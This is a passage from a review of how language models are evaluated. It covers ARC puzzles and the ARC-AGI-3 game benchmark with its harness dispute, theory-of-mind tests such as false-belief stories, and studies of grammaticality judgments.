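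Testers can partly avoid judging rules by using more test grids, because a rule that works by coincidence will probably fail on one of them. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids each. The most accurate model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model had an independent 63.5% chance on each grid, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time, so the models probably did have reliable rules for some puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues tested only models with public weights, so their results don't show how the leading commercial models would do.

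### Text and pictures

Beger and colleagues also gave the models the puzzles as pictures. Accuracy fell sharply, but the models' ability to state the rule fell much less. The percentages here are out of all 480 test items, whether the grid was right or wrong:

| Model | Right grid, text | Intended rule, text | Right grid, pictures | Intended rule, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 57% | 29% | 40% |
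| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 46% | 6% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 58% | 7% | 14% |

Accuracy overstates how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule when the puzzles were presented as text, but understates it for all three models when they were presented as pictures. With pictures, Gemini stated the intended rule four times as often as it produced the right grid.

The models often misread the picture, getting the grid size wrong, putting objects slightly out of place or confusing colours. Such errors affected about half of o3's answers and more than three quarters of Gemini's. o3 got 29.2% of the grids right when it could use Python to process the image, but only 5.6% without it. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) had already found that GPT-4 did substantially worse on ConceptARC with pictures than with text.

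If a test is meant to measure abstract reasoning, reading a picture accurately and writing out the answer are both auxiliary demands. Puzzles about cleaning up a pattern require the solver to reproduce most of a large grid, and o3 got 47% of them right with text, while people got 89%. In puzzles about counting, the answer is often a single row or column, and o3 got 80% right, while people got 61%.

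The scores also depended on how strictly Beger and colleagues judged the format of the answers. Without Python, Claude got 60.2% of the text puzzles right, but 72.5% when they also accepted correct grids in the wrong format, for example with misplaced commas, which would put it level with people.

Presenting a puzzle as text can also make some patterns harder to spot. A vertical line is obvious in a picture, but in text it is a series of numbers spread across several rows. This may be one reason why models tended to write rules about cells, rows and columns, while people more often wrote rules about objects and shapes.

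### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, has up to five keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover how the game works and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

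The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people who are playing for the first time. For each level it completes, the formula is:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

The human figure is the median number of actions taken by people who completed the level. In ARC Prize's example, that figure is 10. A model that also takes 10 actions scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A model that takes fewer actions than the human figure can score at most 115% on a level.

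Each level is weighted by its number, so in a game with five levels, the fifth counts five times as much as the first. A model that completes only the first four, at human speed, gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5), or about 67%. Speed is measured in game actions, so the time a model spends thinking before each action doesn't affect its score.

ARC Prize reports that people can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100%. In one game listed in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, six of the ten players finished all seven levels and one finished none. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Someone who finished every level but took 50% more actions than the median would score 44%. The original scoring was stricter because ARC Prize compared players with the second-best person on each level before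 it switched to the median.

Language models could hardly play these games at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Six months after the launch, a model scored 99.9%, though only under certain test conditions.

### What a model remembers between moves

The dispute over test conditions began in July 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and is allowed to do.

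The official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, leaving only a record of moves with brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest entries. The model therefore had to work out the game again on every turn, and gradually lost track of what it had already tried.

OpenAI changed two settings, retained reasoning and compaction. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. Compaction summarises a conversation that has grown too long, whereas the official harness cuts off the beginning. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in finding the test at fault, but the foundation later obtained a similar result itself.

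When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation tested it in two ways. Its standard harness let Astra choose which notes to carry forward. A second harness, the "provider adapter", used OpenAI's own system for keeping the model's reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks:

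| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra thinking made hardly any difference with the adapter but a large one with the standard harness, probably because the standard harness left Astra to reconstruct so much on every turn. In the top row, where reasoning effort was set to none, Astra should have had little private reasoning to keep, yet the adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. This suggests that retained reasoning isn't the whole explanation. Much of that gain presumably came from compaction or some other difference in how the adapter handled the history.

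At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra also took fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected models to need much more trial and error than people, even once the models could win. Astra's results are strong evidence that it did not win by trying everything, although it may have considered many moves before making each one.

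Its notes suggest how it represented the games. For example, `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` is an ordered plan for adjusting two mechanisms, which it identified by their colour numbers. On a model-based account of understanding, notes like this are better evidence than the score because they record the parts of the game and how to change them.

### Which system the score describes

The ARC Prize Foundation prefers the standard harness for comparing companies because it gives every model the same minimal interface. The foundation points out that this harness provides all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. It believes that an artificial general intelligence should be able to win under these conditions.

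OpenAI prefers its own settings because it trains its models with them and uses them in its products. A test that removes them measures a system that ChatGPT customers never use. Chollet partly accepted this argument. The Decoder reports that he saw "a potential parity issue" in giving different companies different settings, but found it acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both scores.

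The two sides want to know different things, so neither is simply right. The standard score describes a model that has to manage a long game using its own notes. The adapter score describes the model together with OpenAI's memory system, which outsiders can't fully inspect. In the terms of *Machine understanding*, the model with the memory system is an embedded system. The model with only its notes arguably is too, since it also depends on software to pass the notes along.

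The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* has a misleading title. The adapter contains no solutions to the games. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same help with memory but scored only 38.3% on the public games, so the near-perfect score required a better model as well as a better harness.

The choice of harness can even change which model comes first. In this table, the standard scores for the three newer models come from Faisal, and Claude's adapter score comes from ARC Prize's results table, which lists adapter scores for the other models:

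| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude leads by 11 points on the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads slightly with the adapter. Both models score so close to 100% with the adapter that those results are little help in judging which is better. The standard harness separates them more clearly, but its scores may mainly reflect how well each model writes notes for itself.

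Other systems add tools as well as memory. In one experiment, the foundation let GPT-6 Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, the model built separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the guards' movements, and another to check its predictions against what happened. In June 2026, Tufa Labs won an interim contest prize with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python (ARC Prize, 2026). Tufa Labs then won the ARC-AGI-3 contest in December with 72.6%. Scores like this measure what a model can do with a programming language, and reaching the same score without tools would be harder.

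The adapter seems fairer than the standard harness for comparing models with people. The human testers had no code or scratch pad, but they could remember what they had just been thinking. Comparing people with a model that has been denied this memory is an example of what Millière and Rathkopf call anthropocentric bias. A fair human baseline for the standard harness would require people to forget their reasoning after every move and continue from their notes. Many would probably score well below 48%.

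## Theory-of-mind stories and games

The guards in ARC's maze game follow rules that a player can learn by watching. People are harder to predict because they act on what they believe, and their beliefs may be false. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others know, believe and want "theory of mind". They often test it in children with short stories. In 2023, a dispute began over what it means when a language model passes the same tests.

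### The false-belief task

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the best-known test in 1983. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) gives this version. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. Where will John look for the cat when he comes home?

The right answer is the basket. Three-year-olds tend to get this wrong, and Keller and Eisenmann say that children develop a theory of mind between the ages of four and six. The test works because John is mistaken. If Mark hadn't moved the cat, a child could answer correctly just by knowing where it is, without thinking about what John believes.

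In another version, the unexpected-contents task, a character finds a closed container with a misleading label. The child has to say what the character thinks is inside.

Passing these tests takes other abilities too. A child has to set aside what they know about the cat. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this is the hard part for people, and that it may be easy for a language model because the model has no point of view of its own to set aside. If so, a pass is weaker evidence of theory of mind in a model than in a child. A model has also probably trained on many stories like this one.

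### Forty new tasks with controls

A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks for Kosinski, 20 of each type, to make memorised answers less likely. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to complete a sentence in which she phones a friend about the bag. Each task also has three control stories in which the character isn't mistaken. The last column shows how often GPT-4 gave the correct word in 1,000 attempts.

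| Version | What happens | Correct word | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Sam reads the label but doesn't look inside | chocolate | 100% |
| Open bag | Sam looks inside, then reads the label | popcorn | 88.5% |
| Correct label | The label says "popcorn" | popcorn | 99.7% |
| Informed character | Sam's cousin tells her what is in the bag | popcorn | 99.6% |

Four more stories swap the popcorn and the chocolate. After each of the eight stories, a separate prompt tests whether the model can identify what is really in the bag. A model must give 16 correct answers to solve one task.

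GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds solve in studies of children. GPT-3.5 and davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3, each solved 20%, which is below the average for three-year-olds. This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because scoring is usually easier in studies of children. Here a model had to get every answer in a task right to solve it, so a model with an independent 90% chance of getting each answer right would solve about 19% of the tasks.

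davinci-003 scored 90% on Kosinski's original stories, 60% after he revised them, and 20% after he added the controls. A model that always assumes the character is mistaken would pass every false-belief story and fail the controls, so davinci-003 may have been doing this. But part of the drop could come from having to get more answers right. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%, so always assuming a mistake can't explain most of its success.

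Kosinski also showed GPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time. At first it predicted that Sam would tell her friend about popcorn. Its prediction began to shift to chocolate when the story mentioned the label, but became certain only after the story said that Sam doesn't look inside. If GPT-4 had merely repeated the label, its prediction would not have depended on that last detail.

### The transparent bag

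Kosinski's first results came out in February 2023 without the controls, and Ullman (2023) soon replied in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. Ullman made small changes to the stories that should have reversed the answers. In one, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn and the label shouldn't fool her. davinci-003 still answered that she believes the bag is full of chocolate. In an informal trial of later models, described in *a tom test popcorn or chocolate*, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 made the same mistake, while Claude 3 Opus answered "popcorn".

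Ullman argues that researchers should start sceptical, and that failures like this should outweigh a high average score. Kosinski objects that Ullman altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that eight failures on hand-picked stories don't show how often a model fails. That is true, but a single pair of stories can still be informative. If a model answers "chocolate" whether or not Sam can see the popcorn, it probably wasn't considering what she could see in the original story either.

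Kosinski's other objection is more persuasive. A child may fail an intelligence test because one item uses the word "regatta", and davinci-003 may have failed because it didn't understand transparency. The right answer to Ullman's story depends on several steps:

1. The bag is transparent.
2. Sam can therefore see what is inside.
3. She recognises it as popcorn.
4. She therefore believes that the bag contains popcorn, whatever the label says.

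Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the story a little at a time to find out where models go wrong. They concluded that models often fail because they don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. According to Keller and Eisenmann, many of the errors disappeared when the story stated such things outright.

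This shows that the models could often infer what Sam believes from what she sees. But it only partly excuses their errors, because knowing what other people can see is arguably part of theory of mind. Psychologists have a "See-Know Task" to test whether children connect seeing with knowing. Also, a story that states that Sam recognises the popcorn nearly gives away the answer.

More recent models still have trouble judging what other people perceive. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions covering 46 kinds of theory-of-mind task. The best models, including GPT-5.1, got over 80% right overall, and most questions from established tests were easy. But on questions about what someone else perceives, the median score was only about 20%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the models must have favored some of the wrong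 options. They had to answer with only a letter, so they might have done better with written reasoning.

People don't always pass Ullman's kind of test either. Strachan and colleagues gave similar altered stories to 757 people, who failed half of the alterations. We wouldn't conclude from this that people lack theory of mind, so a model's failure on one of these stories is weak evidence that the model lacks it. It isn't clear whether people and models fail for the same reason. Either could be following a familiar script or overlooking a physical fact such as transparency.

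### Irony, hints and faux pas

False-belief stories test only one part of theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise irony, take hints, notice faux pas and explain "strange stories" involving things like lies and misunderstandings. Each model took each test 15 times in separate chats, and about 50 people took each test. To check for memorised answers, the researchers added new stories to every test except irony, whose stories were not publicly available. The table shows how the models compared with people.

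| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people |
| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hints | Better | About the same | Worse |
| Strange stories | Better | About the same | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Much worse | Better |

The faux pas results are odd because the model that did worst on most of the other tests beat both people and GPT-4. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no.

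GPT-4 recognised that Jill would feel hurt, but usually answered that the story didn't give enough information about what Lisa knew, which is literally true. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every story right. The original question had hidden this ability because GPT-4 was too cautious to commit to an answer.

LLaMA2-70B had the opposite problem. Its high score on the original test is weak evidence that it understands faux pas, because the expected answer to the key question is always no, so a model that always assumes the speaker didn't know gets a perfect score. Strachan and colleagues wrote new versions in which the speaker clearly did know, or in which there was no evidence either way. People and GPT-4 adjusted their answers, but LLaMA2-70B answered these two versions in much the same way, and always said that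 someone had made an offensive remark, even when no one had.

### What the tests are supposed to measure

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think researchers disagree about whether models have a theory of mind partly because they haven't decided whether to look for human-like answers or human-like computation, meaning that a model arrives at its answers the way people do. GPT-4 came close to giving human-like answers in Strachan and colleagues' study. Human-like computation is harder to test with stories, because a model can get the same answer in many ways. It is also a stricter requirement than having a theory of mind, since a model might track beliefs accurately by a method people don't use.

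Matthew Riemer and colleagues make a different criticism in their 2025 paper *Theory of mind benchmarks are broken for large language models*. They distinguish predicting what someone will do from adapting to a partner. People who can do one can usually do the other, but a model may correctly predict another player's move and then fail to act on that prediction. They found that models did much worse when they had to use theory of mind in a repeated game.

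Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, found a similar weakness when they had GPT-4o-mini choose what a character would do in 200 simulated conversations. In one, someone asks "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. This may be a request or a real question, depending on who knows about the handle and who knows that the other knows. The model often chose actions that didn't fit the characters' beliefs. But GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

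### What models can learn from text alone

Testing language models on theory of mind can also help explain the ability in humans. Some psychologists think children learn about beliefs partly from language, for example by hearing words such as "think" and "know". A language model's results can show how much a learner could pick up from text.

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models, whose internal numbers are public. They used 12 false-belief stories, each in 16 versions. In half the versions, the character sees the object move. The versions also differ in the order in which they mention the two places. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the two places as the next word, then compared the models' results with answers from 613 people.

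Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. People were right 82.7% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the best models and 56.4% for the average model. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size.

*Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* explains what such results imply about human theory of mind. If a model's probabilities fully predicted people's answers, exposure to language could in principle be enough to explain those answers. But for all 41 models, knowing whether the character had seen the move improved the predictions, so people seem to rely on something else as well.

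People were more likely to name the object's old location when the last sentence began "John thinks the book is in the" than when it began "John looks for the book in the". The models showed the same tendency, and the size of the human effect was near the middle of the models' range. This might be because people often use "thinks" when someone is wrong, which a model could learn from text. Patterns in text could therefore explain the effect of "thinks", but the patterns these models learned don't fully explain how people respond to what a character has seen.

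The study left out the leading commercial models, so a larger model might close the remaining gap. Even that wouldn't show that children learn about beliefs this way, because the models had trained on far more text than most people come across in a lifetime.

### Acting on what players know

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) introduces a game in which a model has to act on what the players know. The model is player A, with B as its teammate and C and D as its opponents. Players enter and leave a room and move objects between containers. One player then has to name what is in a container, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the player answers, A can ask or tell another player what is in a container, for a half-point penalty, or pass without a penalty.

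Suppose B sees an apple go into the bag and leaves the room. D then moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. If B has to name what is in the bag, A should tell B about the ball. If B had stayed in the room, A should pass.

In the self-knowledge task, A leaves while B and an opponent are still inside, and A later has to name what is in the bag. A should ask B, because someone may have changed the contents.

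Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people. The people did well on every kind of task. When models had to act without writing out their reasoning, those released before GPT-5 did no better than chance on any kind of task. Some newer models matched people at judging what others knew, but none did much better than chance on the self-knowledge task. When models could write out their reasoning, the best ones got nearly everything right.

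Ackerman also tested the more capable models on two variations, still without written reasoning. One replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. The other kept the story but asked directly what a player knew, without requiring the model to choose an action.

| Whose knowledge | Normal game | With a list of what players know | Direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |
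| The teammate's | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |

The models could usually choose the right action once they had the list, so they understood the rules. They had trouble working out from the story that they might have missed something. Children also seem to find this hard, and a similar ability appears only after the age of five.

The scoring may exaggerate the problem. A player always loses half a point by asking, but loses nothing by passing if the contents haven't changed. A player who thinks a change is less than 50% likely would therefore do better on average by passing. So passing isn't clearly a mistake in the self-knowledge task, although it is when a teammate has a false belief. But the models also averaged only 61.5% when asked directly, where points don't matter, so they probably did have trouble recognising the limits of their own knowledge.

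The game's results also support Riemer and colleagues' distinction. When asked what a mistaken teammate believed was in the container, the models were right 99.7% of the time. But when they had to inform a teammate whose belief was false and pass if the belief was true, they averaged only 64.3%. Their most common mistake was telling players things unnecessarily. Testing them with the direct question alone would have greatly overestimated how well they could use this knowledge.

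### Inferring a strategy from a player's choices

In a longer game, researchers can try to work out how a player makes decisions. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* with 251 people and 2,099 model "agents". The agents were repeated runs of four models, so the large number makes the results more precise without making them apply to more models.

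In the first game, the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while the employer chooses whether to inspect. Working is better if the employer inspects, and shirking is better otherwise. The employer is a program that learns from the player's choices over 150 rounds. Some models also had to predict the employer's choice before making their own. Payoffs in the table are on a scale from 0 to 1.

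| Player | Rounds worked | Rounds in which the player switched | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.6% | 45.5% | 0.545 |
| GPT-5 | 34.3% | 53.1% | 0.533 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.8% | 4.4% | 0.371 |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 46.6% | 69.6% | 0.556 |
| DeepSeek | 1.4% | 0.4% | 0.359 |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 39.6% | 39.3% | 0.502 |

GPT-5 did about as well as people without making a prediction first. GPT-4.1 matched people only when it was prompted to make a prediction first, as if it otherwise didn't take the employer into account.

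Sohail and colleagues then compared four strategies that could have produced these choices:

- **A fixed mix** chooses at random in set proportions and learns nothing.
- **Reinforcement learning** repeats whatever has paid off.
- **Fictitious play** estimates how likely the employer is to inspect, based on the employer's past choices.
- **Influence play** does the same, but also considers how the player's own choices will affect the employer.

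To see how a belief might change in fictitious play, suppose the player thinks there is a 50% chance of an inspection, and then the employer inspects. The player moves the estimate part of the way towards 100%. If the learning rate is 0.3, the new estimate is:

0.5 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.65

Now suppose the player had worked in that round. Reinforcement learning favours working again, because working was rewarded. Fictitious play also favours working, because another inspection now seems more likely. In influence play, the player also has a reason to shirk, because the employer has just seen them work and may see less need to inspect. One round is little evidence of which strategy a player is using, but the differences accumulate over 150 rounds.

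The analysis has four steps:

1. Write each strategy as a formula that gives the probability of working in the next round.
2. Adjust the numbers in the formula, such as the learning rate, to fit the player's choices.
3. Estimate how well each formula would predict choices that weren't used to fit it.
4. Let the best formula play the game and check whether it behaves like the player.

Influence play best predicted the choices of both people and GPT-5. Reinforcement learning best predicted those of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek when they chose directly. With the prediction step, the best predictor was influence play for GPT-4.1 and fictitious play for DeepSeek.

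This is better evidence than a story score because the methods predict different choices, while a correct answer to a story is often compatible with several methods. A simpler method could have matched a model's choices best, and for some models it did.

However, the best formula only has to beat the other candidates, so it can still describe a player badly, as the fourth step shows. When the reinforcement-learning formula for DeepSeek played on its own, it worked in 66% of rounds, while DeepSeek had worked in 1.4% and had hardly been learning. For GPT-5, influence play reproduced how often the model worked and how much it earned, but it switched choices in only 42.6% of rounds instead of 53.1%, so it is an incomplete description of GPT-5's play. For people, influence play reproduced all three figures closely.

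A sophisticated strategy doesn't guarantee good predictions either. Influence play also best fit Gemini 2.0 Flash's behavior with the prediction step, yet Gemini predicted the employer's choices worse than chance.

The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs. The simplest didn't reason about the player, and the other two reasoned one or two steps ahead. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. It did better against the more sophisticated programs, while people did slightly worse. According to the fitted models, GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to each program, while people clearly did so only against the simplest. But players who made the right adjustment more often didn't reliably score higher, so the adjustment may not explain GPT-5's higher scores.

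GPT-5 could also see the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to remember the earlier rounds and choose within three seconds. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same record would have made the comparison fairer. Limited memory may have put people at a disadvantage here, as it did the models in ARC-AGI-3's standard harness.

The opponents were programs, although the people had been told they were playing against another person. GPT-5 could have won by finding patterns in the last ten rounds, without working out what its opponent expected. The candidate strategies for rock-paper-scissors did not include a general search for patterns, so the analysis could not have identified one if GPT-5 had used it.

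## Nested sentences and grammaticality judgments

In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 could look back at the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them. Unequal conditions like these also shaped two disputes about grammar. In both, researchers reported that people could do something language models couldn't, and other researchers then changed how the models were tested and got the opposite result.

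### Two subjects waiting for their verbs

In "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", each subject gets its verb before the next subject arrives. A centre-embedded sentence puts one clause in the middle of another, so two subjects wait for their verbs at the same time:

"The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red."

In English, a verb has to agree in number with its subject. To get both verbs right, a reader has to keep track of which noun goes with which:

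1. "Keys" is plural and needs a verb, but a new clause starts first.
2. "Man" is singular and needs a verb too.
3. "Cabinets" only helps to say where the man is, so it needs no verb.
4. The first verb belongs to "man", so it is "holds".
5. The second verb belongs to "keys", so it is "are".

The word "holds" is a good test because two simple shortcuts get it wrong. Matching the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinets", gives "hold", and so does matching it to the first noun, "keys". A tester can give a model the sentence up to the verb and check whether it assigns a higher probability to "holds" than to "hold", which would happen half the time by guessing.

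In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested 61 psychology students and a recurrent network on nested Italian sentences. They had found that the network used only a few of its 1,300 units to remember whether a distant subject was singular or plural. They correctly predicted that the outer subject would occupy those units and leave no room for the inner one. When the two subjects differed in number, the network usually made the inner verb agree with the outer subject, so it did worse than guessing.

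The students also made more mistakes on the inner verb than on the outer one, although the inner verb is closer to its subject. But they did better than chance on the hardest sentences, if barely (p = 0.028, so luck alone would produce such a result about 3% of the time).

Transformers at first seemed to have the same problem as the recurrent network. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 in English. The models made hardly any mistakes on the inner verb until a phrase like "near the cabinets" was added, which made all four fall below chance. This happened in only one of the eight combinations of singular and plural nouns, the one in the example above, so the title is broader than the result. The human data came from the Italian students.

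### What the students had that the models lacked

The students and the GPT-2 models took quite different tests:

| | Students | GPT-2 models |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | To look for errors in grammar or meaning | None |
| Practice | 40 sentences at the start of each of two sessions | None |
| Feedback | After every sentence | None |
| Task | Judge a whole sentence | Compare two forms of a verb |

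Andrew Lampinen, a cognitive scientist, suspected that humans had done better because of their instructions and practice. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how he tested this with Chinchilla, a much larger model from 2022. He put several example sentences before each test sentence, as a rough equivalent of the students' training. Chinchilla then did better than the students had, even on the hardest sentences. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* reports that it also handled deeper nesting than the students had faced.

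Lampinen also reanalysed the students' answers in chronological order. Even after the practice session, the students seem to have been close to chance the first few times they saw a difficult structure. So the score that put them ahead of the models came partly from what they learned during the experiment. Near-chance accuracy is still better than GPT-2's below-chance result, but it doesn't show the effortless grasp of nesting that the original comparison suggested.

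A handful of examples is unlikely to have taught Chinchilla English agreement from scratch. More probably, the examples indicated which of its existing abilities to use. If they did teach it the task, its score doesn't show its earlier ability, but the same problem applies to the scores of the students, who got feedback on 540 sentences.

Chinchilla's size could be another explanation, since it is far larger than GPT-2. But GPT-3 is also far larger, and *Language Models as Models of Language* notes that GPT-3 did no better than chance on the same kind of sentence without examples. This suggests that the examples made much of the difference, though Chinchilla and GPT-3 are different models.

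Some conditions put the students at a disadvantage. They saw one word at a time, for a quarter of a second each, and couldn't look back, while a transformer has access to all the earlier words at once. The students were also scored differently, only on how many errors they caught, so a student who was quick to reject sentences would have done well. The comparison could therefore be unfair to either the students or the models.

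GPT-2 and Chinchilla are old models. Since Chinchilla could already beat the students, it would be surprising if current models couldn't. To find out whether people have any advantage over models before practice, researchers would have to test both without examples or feedback and count only each person's first few answers.

### Asking whether a sentence is correct

The second dispute was about what to measure. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They asked this ten times for each of 80 sentences, half of them grammatical, covering eight areas of grammar. The last two columns of the table below are derived from the first two.

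| Model | Answered "yes" | Right overall | Right on grammatical sentences | Right on ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 60.0% | 59.0% | 69.0% | 49.0% |
| davinci-003 | 89.1% | 55.6% | 94.7% | 16.5% |
| ChatGPT | 75.0% | 57.0% | 82.0% | 32.0% |

davinci-003 looks excellent on grammatical sentences, but only because it said yes to nearly everything. The models also contradicted themselves. On average, nearly two of the ten answers to a question disagreed with the other eight. The 80 people who took the test were much better at spotting ungrammatical sentences, and they became more accurate and consistent as sentences came up again.

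Dentella and colleagues argue that this is the right test because linguists use the same kind of question to find out what people know. Someone who has learned the past tense of "eat" will reliably reject "I eated an apple". People may make mistakes because they are tired or distracted, but that can't explain a model's errors.

The inconsistency is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the researchers used the default settings, under which the software picks its words partly at random. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 80% would then answer "no" about twice in ten attempts, even if nothing inside it had changed. Dentella and colleagues respond that randomness should affect only how a model words its answer, not whether the answer is yes or no. That is a reasonable requirement for a product, but failing to meet it tells us little about a model's grasp of grammar.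 The bias towards "yes" is a more serious problem, because it remained when the researchers counted only each model's most frequent answer to each sentence.

### Comparing probabilities instead

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that the question also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means. They preferred to compare the probabilities a model assigns to the sentences in a minimal pair, which differ only in the relevant point of grammar, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

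With a direct question, the tester asks the model which sentence is better, or whether one of them is correct, and looks at the answer. With the probability measure, the tester asks nothing. The tester calculates how likely the model would be to produce each sentence, by multiplying the probabilities of its words. Both sentences start with "Every child", so only the rest matters. With made-up numbers:

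| Sentence | Probability of "has" or "have" | Probability of "studied" next | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every child has studied | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| Every child have studied | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.000003 |

The model gives the grammatical sentence about 33 times the probability of the ungrammatical one, so it passes this test. It could still answer "yes" when asked whether "Every child have studied" is correct.

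Hu and colleagues wrote a partner for each of the 80 sentences and applied this measure to the two davinci models. Both models did perfectly or almost perfectly in every area except centre embedding. One of the ungrammatical sentences in that area was a longer version of "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired was stolen." This sentence has three subjects but only two verbs, because the verb for what the athlete did with the trophy is missing. People also had trouble with the centre embedding sentences, judging only 47.1% of them correctly.

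People also accepted a sentence more often when the models gave it a higher probability relative to its partner, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.67 for the two models (1 would be a perfect match). Some of the answers counted as people's mistakes may have been correct. For example, 43% accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had classed as ungrammatical.

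Hu and colleagues then asked direct questions again, but matched the conditions for people and models more closely. In the original study, people had to press C for correct or N for incorrect, while models could give any reply. When the models got the same instructions as people, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but davinci-002. Both davinci models were still close to chance, but two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, scored higher than people. So the newer models could answer direct questions about grammar, at least when told how to respond.

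Wording can greatly affect the results of such tests. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, cites findings that trivial changes to a prompt, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, can shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

### Can a probability show that a sentence is ungrammatical?

Dentella and colleagues were not convinced. In Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, they make three objections.

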